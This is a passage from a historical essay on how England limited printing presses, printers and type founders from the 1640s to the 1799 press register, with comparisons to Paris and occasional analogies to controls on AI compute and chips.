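| 1642 | – | 4,188 | 2,134 |

Thomason's copies are a poor measure of growth because the rise from 22 to more than 2,000 mostly reflects how hard he was collecting. The catalogue figures, which are better, show output more than doubling in 1641 and nearly doubling again in 1642.

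But the number of titles doesn't measure the amount of printing. *Histrio-Mastix* had more than a thousand quarto pages, so each copy took at least 125 sheets. The news pamphlets of the 1640s usually had four to eight pages, which took one sheet at most. A printing house that switched from books like Prynne's to newsbooks could issue far more titles without printing more sheets. Some of the surge must have come from this change, which existing presses could handle.

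Most historians have treated the end of censorship as the main cause, but Clegg notes that the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have challenged this. London in 1641 had a rebellious Parliament and a minister on trial for his life, and people would have wanted to read about them under any licensing system. Demand and weak enforcement probably reinforced each other, since printers had reason to take some risk for a pamphlet that sold out in a day.

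### Parliament tries the same thing

Parliament, like the King, disliked an uncontrolled press. In June 1643 it passed *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, which restored the book licence and the Stationers' searches and allowed searchers to break down doors. Its members complained that Stationers, printers and people from unrelated trades had set up so many private presses "in corners" that no amount of effort could find them all. Some printers had also pirated the most profitable books of the Company's agents, in revenge for being informed on.

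According to Mendle, John Milton and other critics thought this ordinance hardly different from the decree of 1637. It was similar as censorship but much weaker as chokepoint enforcement, because it set no limit on printers or presses and had no rules for joiners or type founders. Parliament had brought back the censor without the small, known group of printers that had made his job possible. Mendle judges the ordinance only partly successful.

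Six years later, in September 1649, Parliament tried to restore some of the missing controls with *An Act against Unlicensed and Scandalous Books and Pamphlets*. The act blamed the trouble on "the multitude of Printing-houses" in out-of-the-way places. It confined presses to London and the two universities, except for one in York and another in Finsbury that printed Bibles and psalms. It repeated the notice rules for landlords, joiners, smiths and founders almost word for word, extended them to imported presses, and required the Company to record every notice in its register. It also brought back the £300 bond.

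The penalties were milder. A joiner who secretly built a press now risked a £5 fine, and anyone who printed in a forbidden place would lose his equipment and pay £20, but nobody would be whipped for working an unauthorised press. The Act still set no maximum number of printers.

The bonds produced a rough census. Plomer found sixty names in the state papers for 1649 and 1650, and he describes the London trade as three times the size that the 1637 decree allowed. His comparison is only approximate, because the sixty include university printers, whom the decree had not counted in its twenty, as well as two type founders (one of them Grismand) and two booksellers named Royston for whom he could find no presses. The list also leaves out some people who did have presses. The number of printing houses had certainly more than doubled in twelve years, and it may have tripled.

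Most of the names were new. Plomer thinks that only Alsop, Harper and Richard Bishop survived from the original twenty, and that a widow or a son held three more of the places. But his own book records that another of the twenty, Richard Hodgkinson, printed a large folio in 1655. Some of the newcomers had been apprentices and journeymen under the old rules, the men article 20 was meant to keep in work. Others came from outside the Company.

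The Act expired in September 1651. Members of Parliament revived it in January 1653 with *An Act for reviving of a former Act*, complaining again that printing houses had multiplied. This time they let the Council of State decide how many could stay open and how many presses and apprentices each master could have. Parliament had taken more than eleven years to return to the idea of a limit, and by then enforcing one meant closing businesses that had been running for years.

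### Were presses any cheaper?

The design of the press does not seem to have changed. In both 1643 and 1649, Parliament ordered its searchers to carry off the "Nut, Spindle" and other parts of any illegal press. The spindle was the big screw that forced the platen down, and the nut was the block it turned in, so these were still the wooden screw presses of Elizabeth's reign. The trades that had to give notice were the same in 1649 as in 1637: a joiner or carpenter for the frame and a smith for the ironwork.

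Prices are harder to judge. The £165 for Snodham's printing house predates the decree and covers everything in the building, so it cannot show whether a press cost less in 1645 than in 1635. But nothing in how people made presses would explain a sharp fall, and timber, iron and skilled labour were unlikely to become cheaper in wartime.

Setting up as a printer probably did become cheaper. A printer of eight-page pamphlets needed far less type than a printer of folios, and his customers did not care how the printing looked. Plomer describes printers of the 1640s using any old type they could find, along with ornamental letters that had belonged to printers a century earlier. Snodham's type was already worn when it was sold in the 1620s. It soon passed to Harper, who was printing unlicensed pamphlets in 1641 and was still in business when the Council of State collected its bonds.

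The growth of printing in the 1640s is a bad precedent for what falling compute costs might do to controls on AI. Someone who wanted to print in 1642 needed the same press as in 1637 and could order it from the same joiner, but was much less likely to be whipped for printing. The growth shows how quickly a trade can expand when the law stops restricting it, provided that the equipment is easy to build and trained people are waiting to use it.

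## The 1662 Licensing Act and the count of presses in 1668

Two years after Charles II returned to the throne in 1660, Parliament stated the case for chokepoint enforcement more plainly than Star Chamber ever had. In the preamble to the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, it blamed the "general licentiousnes of the late times" for a stream of seditious and heretical books. It declared that "no surer meanes can be advised" to stop them than reducing and limiting the number of printing presses.

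The restored monarchy treated the press acts of the 1640s and 1650s as void because no king had agreed to them, so Parliament needed a new law. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) adds that nobody realistically expected Star Chamber to return. A first bill failed in 1661 because the Commons refused to exempt peers' houses from searches. In May 1662 Charles II told the Commons that only the bill for settling the armed forces would do more than the press bill for the peace of the kingdom. The Act became law nine days later, with the exemption for peers included.

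### What changed from 1637

Much of the Act came from Star Chamber's 1637 decree, including the limit of twenty master printers, the two or three presses allowed to each and the £300 bond. The biggest change was how London would get down to twenty. Star Chamber had named twenty men and shut out everyone else, whereas Parliament let every existing master printer carry on but allowed no new ones until the number had fallen to twenty "by death or otherwise". After that, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London would fill each vacancy.

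Relying on attrition spared Parliament from closing dozens of working businesses, but it was slow. London had 59 master printers in May 1663, so the number had to fall by 39 to reach twenty. If a master ran his printing house for 25 years on average, two or three would have died or retired each year, and the reduction would have taken fifteen years or more, far longer than the two years for which Parliament passed the Act.

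The penalties were milder than Star Chamber's. Anyone who set up or made a press, let a room for printing or bought type without telling the Stationers' Company faced a £5 fine, the sum the 1649 Act had set for joiners. Half of it went to whoever sued, so an informer could earn fifty shillings. A printer who broke the Act lost the right to work for three years, and for life if he did it again. Judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment, though not death or maiming.

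The Act kept the rules on letter founders, although Deazley writes that it abandoned them. Section X keeps the limit of four master founders and has the Archbishop and the Bishop choose them, and section XII lets each founder have between one and three apprentices, depending on his rank in his company. The limit probably mattered as little as it had in 1637, because London had only three type foundries of any note in the second half of the century. When Joseph Moxon, the author of the printing manual, gave up his foundry in 1683, two firms shared the whole English trade.

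The Stationers also lost their monopoly on searching. The Company's master and wardens could still enter printing houses, bookshops and binderies, but only with a constable, and only if they knew or had some probable reason to suspect that printing or binding was under way there. Messengers of the King's Chamber could make the same searches on a warrant from the King or a secretary of state. Searching the house of a peer, or of anyone outside the trades listed in the Act, required such a warrant. Sir Richard Knightley, who sheltered the Marprelate press at Fawsley, was outside those trades, so the wardens would have needed a warrant to search his house, which they had not needed under the decree of 1586.

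Parliament made an exception for York, allowing a press there and leaving the searches to the Archbishop or the Lord Mayor. It also exempted one London printer by name. Section XXII let John Streater go on printing "as if this Act had never beene made", although he had gone to prison in 1653 for printing seditious pamphlets.

### Searchers with a stake in the trade

The Act still depended heavily on the Stationers' Company, and people who otherwise agreed on little doubted that the Company wanted fewer printers. Early in the reign, eleven leading printers, including Streater, petitioned for a company of their own. They said that booksellers now ran the Stationers' Company and, to keep printing cheap, had admitted far more printers than the trade needed. They blamed this surplus for the number of scandalous books. The petitioners had an obvious interest in saying so, but their economics were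 sound, since booksellers paid less for printing when sixty printers competed for their work than when twenty did.

Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, agreed with them about the booksellers but trusted the printers no more. He thought it would be hard to find even twenty master printers who were able, honest and properly trained. In February 1662, three months before the Act, the government gave him a warrant to search for unlicensed presses. In August 1663 it made him Surveyor of the Press, an official who answered to the secretaries of state. In Deazley's view, responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books passed from the Company to L'Estrange.

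The Company did not give way easily. In 1663 the Attorney General began a legal challenge to its charter. According to *The Records of the Worshipful Company of Stationers*, the challenge was later suspended until L'Estrange had settled with the Company. He was still negotiating in July 1676, when he asked the Company for a bye-law forbidding members to print or conceal unlicensed books, and another punishing offenders with fines and the loss of their shares in its common stock. By the end of September the Company had passed the first bye-law but not the second.

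L'Estrange too made money from the restrictions he enforced, because he held a royal monopoly on printing certain forms and advertisements. A hostile account from the 1670s put his yearly takings at £50 from the Company and £500 from quack doctors, whose advertisements he controlled. He swore to a parliamentary committee in 1677 that he had never taken a penny for licensing a book.

### L'Estrange's plan

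L'Estrange's *Considerations and proposals in order to the regulation of the press* came out on 3 June 1663, a year after the Act and two months before he became Surveyor. He had advised the government on the bill. The pamphlet is mainly interesting as a plan for making a law like this work.

He wanted officials to question type founders, joiners and smiths about every customer they had ever supplied. The Act made suppliers report only new orders, but a wooden press or a fount of type could last for decades, and London had acquired dozens of presses while the rules were weak or absent. Questioning joiners might have revealed these older presses, if they were willing to name old customers and risk losing them. Chip controls that apply only to new sales also miss existing stock, though AI chips go out of date much sooner than a screw press did.

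L'Estrange also wanted to forbid back doors in printing houses. A printer who heard searchers at the front could send his apprentice out the back with the damp sheets, leaving the searchers little evidence to show a court. Blocking a back door cost little, and a searcher could check that it was blocked by walking round the building.

He proposed to pay informers too, and did so as soon as he had the means. The government gave him the official newsbook along with the surveyorship, and in his first issue, on 31 August 1663, he printed a list of rewards:

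| Discovery | Reward |
|---|---|
| A libel being printed | £5 |
| A private press | 40 shillings |
| An unlicensed book being printed | 10 shillings |
| Hawkers selling a seditious book | 5 shillings |

He offered informers two and a half times as much for catching a libel on the press as for discovering a secret press. A hidden press might be idle or printing ballads, but a half-printed libel was evidence of both a crime and who had committed it. Informers could report to his office above a bookseller's shop in Ivy Lane, and he promised them secrecy.

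He admitted in the same issue that finding offenders did little good without punishing them, because a man could make ten times as much from an offence as he paid to settle it. The Act's £5 fines had the same weakness. A printer who expected to make a £10 profit from a pamphlet on an unreported press could pay the fine and keep £5, although he also risked losing his right to work.

### Presses for cards and leather

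L'Estrange wanted the rules to cover card-makers and leather-gilders as well as printers, because their presses could also print. Card-makers ordinarily used their presses to print pictures on sheets of pasteboard, and leather-gilders used theirs to press patterns into hides. Export officials now call equipment with both an ordinary and a sensitive use "dual-use".

Parliament worded the 1662 Act well for type and badly for presses. Section IX required founders to report any letters "which may be used for printing", whatever their intended use. For presses, it mentioned only a "Printing Presse", so a joiner who built a press for a card-maker could reasonably think he had nothing to report. The Act also didn't list card-makers or leather-gilders among its trades, so the Company's wardens would have needed a special warrant to search their workshops, unless the owner also practised a listed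 trade.

A card-maker's press could not print a pamphlet without type, so officials had another chance to catch anyone converting such a press. The chance was poor because so much old type was in circulation.

L'Estrange's proposal would also have had drawbacks. Officials would have inspected people who had never printed a word, and each extra workshop would have left less time for the printing houses where most illegal books came from.

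### Why too many printers meant sedition

L'Estrange put the trade in 1663 at about sixty printers, 160 apprentices and many journeymen. He told the readers of his newsbook that there were "too many of the trade to live one by another". He argued that London did not have enough lawful work for them all, and that the surplus printers took seditious work to make a living.

If L'Estrange was right, the Act's slow reduction in the number of masters was a mistake, because it left some forty surplus masters in business for years with presses, type and not enough work. He wanted to cut the number to twenty at once. He saw that this would put forty masters and their men out of work, which was dangerous by his own theory, so he proposed a relief fund for them.

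The money was to come from booksellers who had sold the *Farewell Sermons*, the last sermons of ministers who lost their churches in 1662 for refusing to conform. L'Estrange estimated that twelve printings of a thousand copies each had made a profit of £3,300 after the cost of paper and printing, or five shillings and sixpence a copy. He proposed to take all of this profit and make up any shortfall with fines on other seditious books. His figures are doubtful because he wanted the profit to look large, and because elsewhere in the same pamphlet he gives the number of copies as 30,000, perhaps counting separate volumes.

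The *Farewell Sermons* also count against his theory. The people who profited from them were booksellers with capital and a wide market, so poverty hardly explains their crime. L'Estrange himself complained that the authorities passed over rich offenders. Poverty may explain why a struggling printer accepted a dangerous job, but someone with money had to offer it. Reducing the number of printers would not have reduced the number of people who wanted to publish.

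### John Twyn's two presses

John Twyn was the kind of printer L'Estrange had in mind. He had a small business with two presses in Cloth Fair, near Smithfield. In the first week of October 1663, L'Estrange raided it and found him printing *A Treatise of the Execution of Justice*, which called for the killing of the King. Twyn and his household had been working on it secretly at night. By the time the searchers got in, somebody had broken up all but one corner of the type and thrown the printed sheets down some stairs.

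Twyn said that a maid who worked for Elizabeth Calvert, a bookseller's widow, had brought him the text and that he had not known what was in it. He had received forty shillings, with more to come when he finished. The job was for a thousand copies of two sheets each, about four reams, so the advance came to ten shillings a ream. John Hodgkins's rate for the Marprelate tracts in 1589 was seven shillings a ream. Even with the promised balance, the pay was low for a job that could get a man hanged, which makes L'Estrange's picture of the desperate printer more believable.

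The court tried Twyn in February 1664. The chief witnesses against him were L'Estrange, the printer Thomas Mabb and Twyn's apprentice, Joseph Walker. None of them was a joiner, smith or founder. Two of the jurors, James Flesher and Thomas Roycroft, were printers with much larger businesses than Twyn's. The jury found him guilty, and he was executed at Tyburn.

The prosecutors charged Twyn with treason because the 1662 Act did not allow a death sentence. They charged the three other men of the book trade tried that week under the common law rather than the Act. In these cases the Act was more useful for authorizing searches than for punishing what the searchers found.

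### The count of July 1668

Officials drew up a list of London's printing houses on 24 July 1668, and five days later they surveyed the presses and workers in each. The list sorts the printers by their standing under the Act:

| Standing on 24 July 1668 | Number |
|---|---|
| King's printers, and Streater under his exemption | 4 |
| Other master printers at work | 20 |
| Printers' widows | 4 |
| Masters when the Act passed, put out of work by the Great Fire | 8 |
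| Printers who had set up since the Act, contrary to it | 4 |

The list also mentions an unnamed Custom House printer. Not counting him, London had 28 lawful printing houses at work. Twenty-four of them, counting the widows, were subject to the limit of twenty. In five years the trade had almost shrunk to that limit, which ordinary deaths and retirements would probably not have achieved until the late 1670s.

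The survey of 29 July records 65 presses in 26 houses, plus two proof presses used for checking pages. It gives no presses for three of the masters on the earlier list, but includes Edward Oakes, one of the four who had set up illegally. The other three, John Darby, John Winter and William Rawlins, are listed without presses, with a note that they were to be indicted at the next session. The true total was therefore somewhat above 65.

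The 65 presses counted in 1668 were more than the 53 of 1583, but 18 of the 65 belonged to the King's printers and Streater, to whom the limits did not apply. The other 22 houses had 47 presses, not far above the forty-odd that the rules allowed twenty masters.

Some printers still ignored the Act's detailed rules. Flesher, who had sat on Twyn's jury, had five presses, though even a former Master of the Company could keep only three without the bishops' permission. Three of the ten workmen at Roycroft's were not freemen of the Company, though the Act required masters to employ only freemen, freemen's sons and apprentices. The government knew both men well, but enforcing these rules was evidently not a priority.

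The survey lists roughly 150 workmen and 23 apprentices. A press working at full speed needed two pressmen and at least one compositor, so 65 presses would have needed close to 200 people. Several small houses had one press and one workman. Many of London's presses must have stood idle for part of the week, so the count overstates how much the trade was printing. L'Estrange's surplus also remained, since some printers still lacked work even though there were fewer of them than in 1663.

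The fall in apprentices, from about 160 to 23, is more striking. L'Estrange's earlier figure was probably a round estimate, and the survey may have missed some apprentices. Even so, a trade training so few boys would have fewer journeymen ten years later, and therefore fewer men able to work a secret press.

### Plague, fire and law

London's printing trade had been through two disasters since 1663. The first was the plague of 1665, which L'Estrange wrote in a letter that October had killed eighty printers. His figure must include workmen, since there were fewer than eighty master printers. The Great Fire followed in September 1666 and burned much of the district where printers and booksellers worked.

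The 1668 list helps to roughly separate these causes. The Fire put eight of the 59 masters of 1663 out of business. Another 28 printing houses were still lawfully at work, which leaves 23 masters unaccounted for. If the 59 did not include Streater and the King's printers, the number unaccounted for rises to 27.

The plague probably accounts for many of these. If it killed eighty people in a trade of at least 220 masters and apprentices, plus journeymen, the death rate was at most about 36%. At that rate it would have killed up to 21 masters, and fewer once journeymen are counted. Old age, debt and prison can explain the rest. Simon Dover, who was tried in the same week as Twyn, died in Newgate prison.

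The Act caused none of this apart from the prison deaths, but it kept newcomers from filling the gaps. In the 1640s, when nothing stopped them, newcomers had at least doubled the number of printing houses. Between 1662 and 1668, officials knew of only four people who had set up illegally. The Act does not explain all of that difference, because a city recovering from plague and fire was a bad place to start a business, and officials could not list presses they had not found. But a rule against new entrants reduces the number of printers much faster when existing printers are dying. Without the plague, the number would probably have taken much longer to fall to the twenty that Parliament wanted.

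The rule was also easier to apply than an order to close, because an official who found Darby at work had only to ask whether he had been a master in 1662. Stopping him was harder. It is unclear whether the indictment went ahead, but Darby kept printing for many years, including a satire by the poet Andrew Marvell that greatly annoyed the government. Other men continued to set up presses after 1668.

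### Six years without the Act

Parliament renewed the Act in 1664 and 1665, then let it lapse in 1679. Deazley dates its revival to 1685, so for six years England had no statute limiting printers, presses or type founders.

The government could still punish people for what they printed. Judges continued to try printers for seditious libel at common law, and in May 1680 Charles issued a proclamation suppressing every newsbook that lacked official permission. These measures could partly replace the book licence, but not the equipment rules. A joiner could now build a press without telling anyone, a founder could sell type to anyone, and a journeyman with a little money could become a master without waiting for an existing master to die.

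Opposition newspapers multiplied in these years, partly because the Act had lapsed. The lapse coincided with the Popish Plot, a supposed Catholic conspiracy to murder the King, and with a long fight over whether his Catholic brother James should succeed him. As in 1641, controls were weak when demand was strong. L'Estrange remained Surveyor throughout, but he had more publications to suppress and fewer legal powers to use against them.

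After James became king in 1685, his Parliament renewed the Act for seven years, and one further renewal kept it in force until 1695. The wording still limited new entry until the number of "they who are now actually Master Printers" had fallen to twenty. In 1662 that phrase had referred to a known group of about sixty. By 1685 most of them were probably dead, and a printer who had set up while the Act was lapsed could argue that he was now a master too.

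## How presses spread after 1695

Until 1695, printers in England could lawfully work only in London, Oxford, Cambridge and York. Most other towns got their first lasting press after Parliament stopped limiting the trade. This is mostly the reverse of a common account of printing, in which presses multiplied until governments could no longer control them.

### Why the Commons let the Act lapse

The 1662 Act came up for renewal in the winter of 1694–95. A Commons committee recommended keeping it, but on 11 February 1695 the House rejected the advice without a division. The Lords put the Act back into the renewal bill. The Commons listed its reasons for dropping the Act, and on 18 April the Lords gave way. The Act expired in May.

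The Commons began their list by observing that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". They added that the courts could punish the writers of treasonable books at common law anyway. According to Deazley, they were more concerned about trade. They objected to the Act's restraints on business, the Stationers' Company's abuse of its position, and the Company's monopoly on the Greek and Latin classics.

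Edward Clarke, the member who carried the list to the Lords, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had written a critique of the Act in 1694. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", which sold badly printed classical texts at high prices.

The Commons wanted to get rid of the Act, so their verdict on it is hardly neutral. Even so, by Deazley's account, they did not argue that presses had become too numerous to police. Resentment of the Company's private interest, which had helped keep the controls going for a century, now helped to end them.

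### Did censorship reduce what people printed?

Two economists, Grajzl and Murrell, have tried to measure whether press controls achieved their purpose. In *A macroscope of English print culture, 1530–1700* (2024), they used machine learning to sort 57,863 texts (83 million words) into 110 topics. They then studied censorship in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Data on the effects of censorship in early modern England* (2025).

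They first scored how severe censorship was in each year, combining information about the period from a large language model with facts from historians' work. They then used a second algorithm to score each document for innovativeness, which they treat as a measure of quality, and also measured the volume of output. Finally, they used existing topic estimates to divide each document among eight themes. Censorship affected only three of these themes.

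Grajzl and Murrell had data on eight themes for each year from 1525 to 1700, or about 1,400 observations. They estimated the effect of censorship with local projections, a method that runs a separate regression for each interval after the event (one year later, two years later and so on). They used the unaffected themes as a comparison. If war or plague reduced all printing, for example, output would fall in all eight themes, and they would not mistake the fall for an effect of censorship.

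They found that censorship reduced output, but that output recovered within a decade. Censorship also raised innovativeness in the affected themes relative to the others, a result they call paradoxical. This may be because censorship discouraged routine writers more than determined ones, so the texts that still appeared were more unusual.

Governments tend to censor more when people write more that alarms them, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Grajzl and Murrell addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that changes the level of censorship but has no other effect on what people write. Their findings held up, both in this test and when three other language models produced the index. The second check offers limited reassurance, because language models are trained on many of the same histories and may repeat the same mistakes.

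A temporary effect could still be useful. Elizabeth's ministers wanted the Marprelate tracts stopped that winter, and probably cared little whether religious controversy would recover by 1598. But the index combines all censorship into one number, so it cannot separate the effect of limiting presses from the effect of licensing books or hanging authors. It also ends only five years after the Act lapsed.

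Future Campus' *History by the numbers* reports that debate in print flourished after 1689, when the government became more tolerant of Protestants with unorthodox opinions. The legal limits on printers and presses remained in force until 1695. If the report is right, the government's tolerance mattered more than the number of presses it allowed.

### Thirteen towns in twenty-three years

William Bonny set up a press in Bristol in 1695, and others opened at Plymouth and Shrewsbury in 1696. Plomer gives dates for many of the towns that followed:

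| Year | Town with a new or revived press |
|---|---|
| 1695 | Bristol |
| 1696 | Plymouth, Shrewsbury |
| 1698 | Exeter |
| 1701 | Norwich |
| 1708 | Newcastle |
| 1709 | Worcester |
| 1711 | Nottingham, Chester |
| 1712 | Liverpool |
| 1716 | Birmingham |
| 1717 | Canterbury |
| 1718 | Cirencester |

This list is incomplete, but the pace was clearly slow compared with London after 1641. Some of these towns had had printers before. Norwich had a press in the sixteenth century, and Worcester's had not operated for more than 150 years.

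The new printers were often men who had trained elsewhere and were now free to move. Stephen Bryan came to Worcester from London. John White, whose father had printed in York since 1680, went to Newcastle. In Norwich in 1706, according to a local chronicle, a distiller with money but no training in the craft set up a printing office and sent to London for a journeyman, Henry Crossgrove, to run it. The 1662 Act would have made this arrangement illegal. For more than a century, London had been training journeymen who had little hope of owning a press.

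Most of these printers soon started a newspaper. Norwich had one in 1701, Bristol in 1702, Worcester in 1709 and Newcastle in 1711. A weekly paper gave a small printing house regular work, which many London printers had lacked. It also made the printer easy to find, since he had to tell his customers where to buy it.

Town governments sometimes welcomed the press. In Canterbury the new printing house issued a broadside naming the mayor, aldermen and councillors who had "promoted and encouraged" printing there in 1717.

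The provincial presses produced very little at first. Stoker (1995), in *The Eighteenth-century short title catalogue and provincial imprints*, counted the surviving titles in a large catalogue of the period's printing. For 1701–10 he found 15,079 from London, 331 from Oxford and 179 from Cambridge. Norwich had 92, Exeter 56, Bristol 21, Shrewsbury 13 and Newcastle 6. Those five towns, where the Act would have made a press illegal, together had 188 titles, little more than 1% of London's total.

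The provinces' share of titles printed in England and Wales rose from about 5% in 1701–10 to about 23% in 1791–1800. These figures are recalculated from Stoker's percentages, which cover English-language printing around the world, including America. The catalogue leaves out newspapers and printed forms, which were much of what a provincial printer produced, so the figures understate provincial output. Stoker also warns that the catalogue covers Bristol and Bath poorly, though it covers Exeter and Newcastle well.

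### Printing houses in London

Figures for London are scarcer after 1695 than before. Alfred Pollard, who edited Plomer's history, explained that the state stopped producing the records historians rely on once it decided to leave printers alone.

The one good list of printing houses from the first half of the eighteenth century dates from 1724, when a printer named Samuel Negus gave the government the names of 75 in London and 28 in the provinces. He classed 34 of the London printers as loyal to George I and the other 41 as people the government could not trust. Of those 41, 34 were "high flyers", meaning strong Tories, and seven were Roman Catholics or nonjurors (who refused to swear allegiance to the King).

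Ministers therefore had roughly the information that the 1668 survey had given Charles II, but no law allowed them to close a printing house on the grounds that there were too many. They could prosecute a Tory printer for libel only after he had printed one.

*The London book trades 1775-1800* (Exeter Working Papers in British Book Trade History, 2007) reports that John Pendred's 1785 book trade directory lists 124 London printers. Ordinary trade directories are almost useless for counting printers. Three from 1772 list only 13 between them, because printers worked in back alleys and the compilers kept to the main streets.

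| Year | London printing houses | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| 1668 | 26 | 65 |
| 1724 | 75 | – |
| 1785 | 124 | about 300 |
| 1818 | about 230 | about 625 |

Only the 1668 figure for presses comes from a count. The 1818 figure is an estimate based on a survey of London's compositors. The number of pressmen was inferred from the ratio of pressmen to compositors in twelve printing houses, then divided by two on the assumption that two men worked each press. The result could easily be wrong by a hundred presses.

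Even so, it is fairly clear that the trade grew mainly by adding small businesses, each of which a searcher would have had to visit. The number of printing houses nearly tripled between 1668 and 1724, then rose by about two-thirds over the next sixty years. The average house had about two and a half presses throughout. Even the Strahan firm, probably the biggest in London up to that time, had only nine in 1800.

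### How few presses the pamphlets needed

From 1712 the government taxed each edition of a pamphlet at two shillings per sheet, however many copies the printer made, so the duty on a two-sheet pamphlet was four shillings. In 1785 the London office collected £359 10s., the duty on 3,595 sheets.

A press could print both sides of about 1,500 sheets in a day, and 1,500 copies was a common edition size. One press could therefore print one sheet of a whole edition each day, or about 300 such sheets in a working year. Exeter Working Papers in British Book Trade History calculates that, at that rate, all the taxed pamphlets of 1785 would have kept only twelve presses busy. Newspapers would have occupied perhaps twenty more, or thirty at most. The rest of London's 300 presses were printing other things.

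Publishers evaded the tax, so the true figure for pamphlets was higher, perhaps much higher. But the forty-odd presses that Star Chamber permitted in 1637 could have produced some 12,000 edition sheets a year, more than three times the total for taxed pamphlets in 1785. So even a perfectly enforced limit on presses would have left London with far more printing capacity than seditious publishers needed.

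The old limits on printing never made capacity scarce enough to stop pamphlets. They helped the censor mainly by leaving him few places to inspect and giving each master printer a valuable position to lose. More printing houses would have weakened both advantages. By 1724 a team that could search three houses a day would have needed 25 days to visit every one in London, compared with about nine in 1668. This made control harder, but a government determined to search could still have done so.

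### What it cost to set up

Cheaper equipment does not seem to explain the growth either. The equipment of Snodham's London printing house sold for £165 in the 1620s. In 1724, Benjamin Franklin was planning to open a small printing house in Philadelphia with equipment from London, and he later recalled estimating its cost at about £100 sterling.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Snodham's equipment was well worn but had served an established business, while Franklin wanted only enough to start. Both sums combine the press and the type. But they are of the same order of magnitude, and a master craftsman or a distiller could have raised either.

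Printers' charges followed a similar pattern. In December 1735 the London printer Henry Woodfall billed the bookseller Bernard Lintot for 3,075 copies of a volume of Alexander Pope's works. He charged two guineas for each sheet of the book, or just under seven shillings a ream. John Hodgkins had printed the Marprelate tracts in 1589 for almost the same rate, seven shillings a ream.

Woodfall's rates varied. He charged Lintot's successor Henry about ten and a half shillings a ream for Pope's *Iliad*, which had smaller type and a shorter run, and another bookseller a little over six for a poem in folio. Hodgkins may also have asked extra because the work was illegal. Most goods cost more in 1735 than in 1589, so printing had probably become somewhat cheaper in real terms, but its price had not collapsed.

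These charges are only a rough guide to the cost of equipment, because most of the money went on wages. In February 1732 the printer William Bowyer employed 23 men (14 compositors and 9 pressmen) to keep four and a half presses going.

Paper was a larger expense than printing. Woodfall paid 25 shillings a ream for the fine paper in the best copies of Pope, more than three times what he charged to print on it. Ordinary paper cost less, but a pamphleteer who got a press for nothing would still have had to buy it.

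The machine had not changed either. Printers used wooden presses until about 1800, when Earl Stanhope introduced an iron one. *The Times* began printing by steam in 1814. Both inventions came more than a century after England stopped limiting presses.

### Dutch type and William Caslon

English printers still depended on Dutch type in the early eighteenth century. In 1710 the London typefounder Thomas James went to Holland to buy copper matrices for casting letters.

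James's choice of matrices mattered because a founder who owned Dutch matrices could cast the same letters in London for decades without ordering from Holland again, while a printer who bought Dutch type had to order more when it wore out. A supplier who sells the means of production gives up most of his control over the buyer. For the same reason, the United States and its allies restrict the sale of chip-making machines as well as chips.

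William Caslon ended English printers' dependence on Dutch type. According to the traditional story, which Plomer finds vague and unconvincing, he began as an engraver of gun-locks and cut his first punches around 1716. Two printers, Bowyer and John Watts, lent him money to set up a foundry, which made sense because they would be among his first customers. He began with an Arabic font for a psalter, then cut the roman and italic letters that made his name. Plomer thinks he modelled them on the best Dutch type.

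Printers soon came to prefer Caslon's type to anyone else's, English or Dutch. From the 1720s until the end of the century they used it for nearly all the best English books and neglected the older foundries, including James's.

Caslon's rivals found it very hard to compete. John Baskerville of Birmingham spent at least £600, and perhaps £800, before he had a fount that satisfied him. He produced some of the most admired books of the century but could not persuade London booksellers to use his type. After his death no English university or foundry would buy it, and a French society bought it in 1779 for £3,700. Joseph Fry, who had modelled his letters on Baskerville's, had to recast his whole stock to look like Caslon's.

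The Caslons lost some business to their own workers. Joseph Jackson and Thomas Cottrell led a dispute over pay at the foundry, were dismissed, and opened their own foundry. Jackson later set up separately and became the Caslons' most successful competitor. After Jackson's death, Vincent Figgins, one of his workers, started another foundry.

For much of the eighteenth century, Caslon dominated England's supply of type more than any of the four founders Star Chamber had named in 1637. His foundry would have been an obvious place to enforce a limit on printing, but no law required him to refuse a customer or even report one, and he had good reason to sell to anyone who paid.

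A restriction on Caslon might not have achieved much in any case, because presses had reached all thirteen towns in the table before he cut his famous roman letters. Provincial printers and their customers put up with poor type. In 1701 Samuel Farley of Exeter printed a 600-page folio on the worthies of Devon and ended his list of misprints by saying there were many others "too tedious to insert".

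### Thirty-six printers in Paris

France, by contrast, kept restricting printing. In 1686 the Crown had fixed the number of master printers in Paris at 36, and the limit lasted until the Revolution, about a century later. London, a somewhat larger city, had more than twice as many printing houses in 1724.

The French limit lasted partly because it suited both the Crown and the printers. The Crown had few printers to supervise, and each of the 36 had a protected business that he could lose by printing the wrong book. The same arrangement had failed in England after 1641 and again after 1695, when Parliament withdrew its support. No French assembly could do that until 1789.

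The limit did not give the French Crown control over what people read. Chrétien-Guillaume de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who supervised the book trade from 1750 to 1763, later wrote that anyone who had read only books published with the government's express approval would have been almost a century behind his contemporaries. His own officials were partly responsible, because they often gave "tacit permission" for books they were unwilling to approve publicly. Printers in Switzerland, the Low Countries and other places beyond the Crown's reach supplied many of the books it would not tolerate at all.

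Paris is therefore the best evidence that a government can limit the number of printers for generations, and that such a limit is not enough to make censorship work. French censorship failed because readers wanted the banned books, officials were lenient, and the limit did not apply to foreign printers.

### The register of 1799

Britain returned to controlling printing equipment in 1799, during its war with revolutionary France. A rebellion had broken out in Ireland the year before, and a secret committee of the Commons reported that societies bound by oaths were plotting with the French. The prime minister, William Pitt, responded with a bill to ban such societies and register every printing press.

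Prescott (2000), in *The Unlawful Societies Act 1799*, describes the printing clauses as the most elaborate in the bill. Anyone who had a press or type had to register with the clerk of the peace, a county official who passed the details to the Home Office. Anyone who sold either had to keep full accounts that a magistrate could inspect. Printers had to put their names and addresses on what they printed and keep an archive of it.

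This was a better design than the 1662 Act. It applied to owners as well as sellers, so it covered the existing presses that the earlier law had mostly missed. A magistrate could also compare a founder's accounts with the register to look for unregistered customers.

It was also much less restrictive, because it did not limit the number of printers. A printer only had to notify the clerk, and did not need a bishop's approval or a vacancy among twenty masters. George Tierney, who led the opposition in the Commons, nevertheless thought the restrictions on printers were worse than an imprimatur, or book licence.

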